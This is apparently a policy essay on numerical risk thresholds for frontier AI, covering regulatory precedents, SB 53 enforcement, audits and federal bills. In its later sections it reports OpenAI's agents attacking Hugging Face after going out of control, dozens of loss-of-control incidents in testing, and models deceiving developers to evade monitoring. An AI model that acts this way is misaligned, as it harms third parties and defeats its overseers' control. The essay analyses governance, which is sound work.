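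Nuclear regulators had less experience to draw on. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors but didn't define the term. No method for calculating the risk from a standard US reactor existed until 1975, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A year later, the agency's advisory committee suggested a limit of 1 in a million per reactor per year for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

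In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the committee proposed a goal of keeping the chance of large-scale fuel melting below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The agency later used the same figure as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. The committee doubted that anyone could convincingly show a much lower chance, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can make several things fail at once. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted reactor would release a lot of radiation. For delayed cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution was thought to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

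The goals that the agency adopted in 1986 define acceptable risk relative to other risks. For someone living near a reactor, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. The NRC notes that the policy setting these goals "was not a regulation", although it influenced later regulatory decisions.

The US limit for commercial rocket launches is binding. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. That allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty or a 1 in 500,000 chance of 50. Operators must also guard against rare but large accidents, for example with a system that can end the flight.

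The figure of 0.0001 is partly an administrative simplification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces it to three older limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million (0.0001) for all three. The rule requires a statistically valid analysis whose results agree with data from past mishaps and tests or are more cautious. After each flight, the operator must compare its assumptions with the flight data and resolve any inconsistencies before flying again.

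Britain has the closest match to the state laws' harm threshold, although the British threshold counts only deaths. Under the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of one community, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near several hazardous installations. It reflects a political decision, because ministers judged the island's risk to be just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it and some improvements had been made.

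HSE cautions that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crowd crush. It describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely "societal" risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once rather than the risk to any one person.

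| Limit | What it covers | Where it came from | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | A rough 1960s accident rate, divided among 100 assumed failures | Guidance on a binding rule that has no number |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Large-scale melting of fuel | An advisory committee's judgment | Proposed goal |
| 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | Harm to the public from debris, toxic gas and blast | Older limits for the separate hazards | Binding |
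| 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site | The risk that ministers accepted at Canvey Island | Guidance |

Limits differ so much between countries that a legislature that wanted to copy another industry could find a precedent for almost any number. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in 1 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch formula for nuclear plants allows an accident with 50 deaths about once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit.

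### One model against three bars

In the invented example of 20 groups planning an attack, a new model raised the yearly chance of a qualifying incident from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent, so it added 0.9 percentage points. The table compares both figures with three possible bars.

| Probability bar (per year) | Total risk, 1.5% | Added risk, 0.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above the bar | Below the bar |
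| 1 in 5,000 | 75 times the bar | 45 times the bar |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15,000 times the bar | 9,000 times the bar |

Under a 1 percent limit, the developer could release the model if the law counted added risk but not if it counted total risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count added risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Counting total risk can also produce absurd results. The baseline of 0.6 percent is 30 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, so applying that limit to total risk would block every model, including one that no attacker would use.

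But a limit on added risk alone can let the total climb. If five models in a row each added 0.9 percentage points, all five would stay under the 1 percent limit, but the yearly risk would reach about 5 percent. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies could include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A law could avoid both problems by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

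Meeting the stricter bars would depend almost entirely on safeguards. To keep the added risk below 1 in 5,000, each group's chance of getting past the safeguards would have to be about 2 percent or less. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 135 realistic attempts by independent teams, all unsuccessful, to show this. For a bar of 1 in 1,000,000, the chance would have to be about 1 in 9,000 or less, and the developer would need about 27,000 failed attempts, which is more than any company could run.

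One in a million seems a natural choice because regulators use it so often, usually for one person's yearly risk of death. HSE treats that level as very low. If every American faced it, about 340 people would die each year. If one in a million were instead the yearly chance of an incident that kills 50 people, the average would be only 0.00005 deaths a year.

A single probability limit also applies equally to an attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 60 million. The Dutch formula deals with this by requiring an accident ten times as large to be 100 times as rare. An AI law could likewise set several limits, with much lower probabilities for the largest disasters.

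### Using a number to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that companies define these thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly risk. In the invented example, a model would reach that limit if it raised the attackers' success rate from 0.2 percent to a little over 0.5 percent, about 2.7 times the baseline. The developer would then work out which test results suggest an increase of that size and set its capability threshold somewhat below them.

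The method does not work with a limit of 1 in 5,000. A model would reach that limit if it raised the success rate by only about 3 percent of its baseline value. No realistic test would detect such a small change, since the results of the largest laboratory trial so far were consistent with both a large reduction and a doubling. The developer would have to assume that any model with relevant abilities had crossed the limit.

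The main argument for starting from risk is that capabilities are only a proxy for it. Without risk estimates, a company might hold back a model over a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack and release another with a 1 in 100 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster without asking how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles, such as society's defenses, may prevent the harm. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

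Koessler and colleagues oppose basing decisions on risk estimates alone, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Until estimates improve, they propose that a high estimate trigger a notice to the company's board or a regulator, or an extra round of testing. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

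Murray and colleagues argued in December 2025 that quantified risk models would let decision-makers create and enforce risk thresholds. They also advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers yet, so the practical disagreement is small. Developers have more to work with than in 2024, including full models of cyberattacks and a large laboratory trial. But the unsuccessful attempt by Anterola and colleagues to derive a limit for biological risk suggests that developers still don't have enough for a strict pass-or-fail rule.

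### The incentive to estimate low

A company that must show its risk is below a set number will be tempted to produce an estimate that low. Koessler and colleagues warn that it could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". In the invented example, choosing values 30 percent lower for three of the inputs would reduce the estimated total risk from 1.5 percent to about 0.5 percent, below a 1 percent limit. The company could do this without lying, since each choice could be defensible on its own.

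Nuclear power shows how much a calculated risk can change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The owner originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After some recalculations, the estimate fell to twice as likely. The new figure may well have been better, but outsiders can't tell from the change alone whether the engineers corrected a mistake or looked for a more comfortable answer. Risk may be even harder to calculate for a frontier model, which may have abilities that no earlier model had, than for two plants with a familiar design.

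A binding limit could also penalize developers for assessing risk thoroughly. If a developer identifies nine unrelated scenarios and estimates each at 0.1 percent a year, the total is about 0.9 percent and the model passes a 1 percent limit. If its analysts then identify two more equally likely scenarios, the total rises to about 1.1 percent and the model fails, even though the danger hasn't changed.

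Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each a different step of the attack. An assessor who sees only one step, such as obtaining a pathogen, can't easily influence the overall estimate. This would help, but the company would still choose the scenarios and could choose assessors with a reputation for low estimates. A regulator could partly address this by publishing a minimum list of scenarios.

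Companies already have an incentive to understate risk, so the similar incentive that a legal number would create isn't a decisive argument against having one. A developer currently chooses both its estimate and the standard for judging it. If the law set the standard, the company could manipulate only the estimate, and outsiders could challenge that if they saw the inputs. But the incentive to understate risk would grow with the penalty for exceeding the number, which is a reason to be wary of a number that automatically blocks a release.

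### How much legal force a number should have

A binding limit would apply to every company, so a cautious developer wouldn't lose customers to a rival that could lawfully accept ten times the risk. Companies could choose the cheapest way to meet the limit, so legislators wouldn't have to name safeguards that might soon be out of date. If most people would reject a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a mass killing, it's hard to justify a law that lets a company accept that chance on their behalf.

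The rocket rule shows that a binding limit can work when operators can check their calculations against real failures. No AI developer could do that for a pandemic. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance that a small-scale attacker with AI help causes an epidemic runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so honest experts could disagree about whether the risk exceeds a 1 percent limit. A court would have little basis for deciding who was right. Ordinary cybercrime produces much more data, so a binding limit might become workable there first.

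Supporters of relying only on capability thresholds can point to aviation as a precedent. Some aircraft software is too complex to test exhaustively, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process for it, with more rigor where a malfunction could do more harm. AI developers could similarly add safeguards as their models became more capable, without claiming to know the probability of a disaster. Engineers can also act on a threshold such as "the model can guide a novice through this procedure", but they can't work out what to fix from a probability such as 1 in 5,000. The weakness of this approach is that somebody still has to decide where to set the threshold. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons as its models approached the old one, and without a risk estimate outsiders had no good way to judge whether the new version was safer.

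The early history of nuclear power supports judging each case separately. Regulators could not have applied a number written into the 1954 law, because nobody could calculate the risk for another two decades. They instead used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and required several layers of protection. AI may be at a similar stage. But an expert agency judged whether each reactor was safe enough to operate. Under the state AI laws, no state agency has to approve a developer's assessment before a model's release, so developers mostly judge each case themselves.

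For now, the best option is probably to state a number as guidance. New York's oversight office, for example, might advise developers to presume that a risk is material if a model, with safeguards in place, could plausibly add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a qualifying incident. Above that level, a developer would have to notify the office, explain its estimate and do more testing. Underestimating the risk tenfold would be more dangerous than overestimating it tenfold, which would delay the company somewhat but not block its product, so the presumption should depend on the upper end of the plausible range.

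People may still treat a guideline as a target. HSE's criteria are widely used in British industry, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and other practitioners, criticizes how people apply them. A company that got just below 1 in 1,000 might stop trying to do better. HSE's framework addresses this by also requiring companies below the intolerable level to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means adding precautions until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI law could impose the same duty, so that a developer whose estimate was 1 in 2,000 would still have to adopt a cheap safeguard that halved it.

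### Who decides, and whether benefits count

By adopting any of these numbers, legislators would be saying publicly that some chance of mass death is tolerable, which they may understandably prefer not to do. But companies already accept some chance whenever they release a capable model, and the people who might die have no say. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* describes a similar division of responsibility in British industry, where Parliament defines the public's attitude to major hazards with help from experts and from the people who might benefit or be harmed.

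Canvey Island is only a partial model for AI. British ministers answered to voters who included the people living near the installations, but California's legislature doesn't answer to people in Lagos or Jakarta, who could die in a pandemic that began with a Californian company's model. An international agreement would be a more legitimate way to represent them, though it would take far longer to negotiate. When choosing an acceptable probability, a state could at least give deaths abroad the same weight as deaths at home.

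Regulators should weigh benefits when they set the limit. The nuclear committee could compare reactors with coal plants because both produce electricity, but no other technology offers the same benefits as a frontier model. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, measuring the benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. It would also include sales that do the public little good.

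Letting a company weigh the benefits again at each release is riskier. HSE's framework normally rules out a risk in the unacceptable region, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Anthropic's policy has no such numerical ceiling, and the company's leadership judges whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A model that speeds up cancer research might deserve a higher limit than one that writes advertisements, but a regulator should decide that before the company has a finished model to sell, because almost any new frontier model could be described as helping medical research.

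## How an assessment can be checked and enforced

Without a probability threshold, a state can't win a case just by showing that a model was too risky to release. It has to prove something more concrete, such as a broken promise, a missing document or a false statement.

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for a penalty, and only if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. A company must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as large, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any large developer.

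The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### Which faults California's law reaches

Broken promises are the easiest violations to prove. If a company promises in its framework that outside virologists will test every new model, then releases one without that testing, the Attorney General needs only the framework and the company's records to prove the violation.

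A bad estimate is much harder to punish. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical pathogen model publishes its figure of 1 in 1,000, and a better analysis would have given 1 in 20. The Attorney General would first have to show that the published figure was false or misleading, although nobody can observe the true probability. The developer could then rely on SB 53's exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Informed people disagree so widely about these risks that many different figures would probably count as reasonable.

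The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in securities law in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a California court took the same approach, "we judge the risk to be very low" would be hard to attack as false. It might still be misleading if readers would assume that the judgment came from months of testing, when two managers had reached it in a brief conversation.

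| Fault | What the Attorney General would have to show | Does SB 53 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a test that the framework promises | The promise and the missing test | Yes |
| Not publishing a summary of an assessment | The assessment and the missing summary | Yes |
| Hiding a bad result | That the omission made the published account incomplete or misleading | Probably |
| Publishing a figure that the company doesn't believe | Internal records of its real estimate | Probably |
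| Making a sincere estimate by a careless method | That the statement was misleading and unreasonable | Only in an extreme case |
| Making a careful estimate that is far too low | That the statement was false, despite the exception | Probably not |
| Following a weak framework honestly | Nothing, since this is generally lawful | No |

Redactions can make it harder to discover that a developer has hidden a result. SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Attorney General could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified. But SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to keep test records.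 A developer that writes a vague summary has nothing to redact, so the five-year rule doesn't apply to the details it left out.

The people who made an estimate are the best witnesses to whether the company believed it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law and report it to the Attorney General. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A contractor who did the same work might not be protected, because the provision covers employees.

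The advocacy group ARI argued in 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and co-authors more positively describe an approach in which companies design their own practices and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. ARI's account seems closer to the law's text, because California receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or routinely inspect the full assessment. Ziosi and co-authors also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

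### The complaints of 2026

Fortune reported that The Midas Project's February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI believed could enable significant cyber harm. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader accusation the group made in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations.

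OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with legal requirements. That answer may be good for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover, but it is weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category.

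OpenAI may have assessed loss of control and left the result out of the system cards, or it may not have done the assessment. Either could be a violation, and the Attorney General could find out which happened from the company's records. But if OpenAI had published a loss-of-control tier for Astra with a short summary, this complaint would not have applied, even if the tier was wrong.

SB 53 did little to address the most serious incident of the year, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception demonstrates "materially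 increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't define how likely a catastrophe must be to meet that test. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, repayment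 of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices. The orders may matter most, because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

The suit relies partly on a discrepancy that a court can check. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, but a judge can resolve that without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman's reply that the suit singles out the company for a problem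 every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the three other nonprofits suing five developers have a harder case. They also rely on unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. A disaster that hasn't happened can't have caused such a loss, so they will need to show some other one.

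### New York, Illinois and the European AI Office

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ more in who checks the results. New York's oversight office could use its rule-making power to close some gaps in California's law, for example by requiring developers to keep their test records or explain how they reached an estimate. But the office has very few staff and will struggle to examine a biological risk model itself, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is no higher than California's. Illinois will instead rely on independent auditors from 2028.

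The European AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The Act scheduled these powers to begin on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

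These powers let the office challenge the risk estimate itself. If a developer rates the risk of a biological attack as "unlikely" because novices can't complete a certain step, the office can have experts test whether novices can complete it. The office could also reject the developer's acceptance criteria as poorly justified, but neither the Act nor the code specifies a number to use instead.

### What an auditor can test

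An audit can check whether the company followed its framework, or whether its risk estimate makes sense. To check compliance, the auditor uses the company's records to see whether staff ran the promised tests, the right people approved the release, and the published summary matches the internal results. An accountant could do much of this. A company can pass this check easily if its framework promises very little.

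An auditor can check some facts from records alone but has to understand the subject to check an estimate. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it needed only the survey records to find that one of the 16 surveyed employees had never directly answered the key question. It had to know enough about AI research to see that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers.

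An auditor can check the arithmetic behind an estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, ask other experts to estimate the same inputs and look for missing scenarios, but cannot confirm the estimate itself. The auditor can also compare predictions about more common events with what happens. Suppose a developer gives each new model a 10 percent chance of having its safeguards seriously broken within six months, and this happens to three of the next five models. If the 10 percent figure were right and the cases were independent, the chance of three or more failures would be less than 1 percent. The auditor would have good reason to distrust the safeguard figure in the developer's catastrophe estimate. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish predictions like this.

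In its June policy framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) proposed that an outside evaluator review the risk estimate itself. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a judgment on the report's rigor, its redactions and the overall level of risk in each category. Anthropic warned that companies might shop around for the most generous evaluator, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned to developers. Random assignment seems more important than the ratings, because an evaluator that can't lose the client has less reason to be lenient.

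Some outside assessors already work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

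The right to ask for a delay could matter because California requires a developer's own summary by launch day. If an assessor's criticism comes out two months later, customers will already be using the model. SB 53's rules on redactions might not help, because they cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and an assessor's report may not be one of them. The arrangements are still an improvement on testing from outside, because someone with an employee's access can see whether staff privately think the risk is higher than the published rating suggests. A case about a false statement would need that kind of evidence.

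### Anthropic's draft bill

State regulators can fine a developer for a bad report, but several federal proposals would let the government block the model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft borrows the states' harm threshold, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, a narrower list than the states' because it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

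The draft also replaces "foreseeable and material" with "foreseeable and imminent". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem under the harm threshold. But a model that could help kill 49 people could usually help kill 51, so the word "imminent" would probably restrict the government far more than the threshold would.

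"Imminent" normally describes how soon something will happen, not how likely it is. If the pathogen model's 1 in 1,000 yearly risk were spread evenly, the chance of an attack on any given day would be about 1 in 365,000. An attacker would also need weeks or months to prepare. A judge who read "imminent" to mean that the attack itself must be close could hardly ever block a model before release. The word has a broader meaning in environmental law. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that a danger from toxic waste can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if people feel its effects much later. On that reading, releasing the pathogen model might create an imminent risk on the first day, but the judge would still have to decide whether a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was high enough to block the release.

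The Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The omission is serious because the main reason to block a model with a small chance of killing millions is the size of that possible harm.

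Critics also dislike the rules for evaluators, who would have to register with the department but could certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

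The draft is weaker than Anthropic's own June framework in several ways. The framework suggested an agency might act if a developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place. It mentioned imminent risk only as a reason for temporary measures or a faster court case. It also recommended exploring licenses for evaluators, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. TechSpot reported that a company spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

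It is reasonable to involve a court, because an agency that can block a model on its own judgment could favor one company or punish another. The June framework proposed court enforcement as one protection against this. Hashim thinks the draft comes from a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. He also thinks its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in a rival bill. But a court could guard against political abuse without requiring imminent danger or ignoring the harm that an order would prevent.

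The draft would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### The bills in Congress and the burden of proof

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the rival FRONTIER Act in July. Critics preferred it to Anthropic's draft because it would set standards for evaluators and make a dangerous model easier to block, although the July version would have overridden the same state laws as Anthropic's draft. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

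Transformer compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none of them is law.

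When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard. Suppose a law blocked any model that added more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and honest experts' estimates of the risk added by a new model ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The government probably couldn't prove that the risk was too high, and the developer probably couldn't prove that it was low enough. The developer could therefore release the model if the burden of proof were on the government, but would have to wait if the burden were its own. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government, whereas an approval rule like Schiff's would naturally put it on the developer.

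Developers can fairly object to that burden, because nobody can prove that a rare event is rare enough, and a strict regulator could block a useful model indefinitely. But the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, so it can reduce the uncertainty much more easily than the regulator can. A law could require the developer to produce a reasoned estimate with a range before release, and require a regulator that rejects the estimate to explain why within a fixed time.
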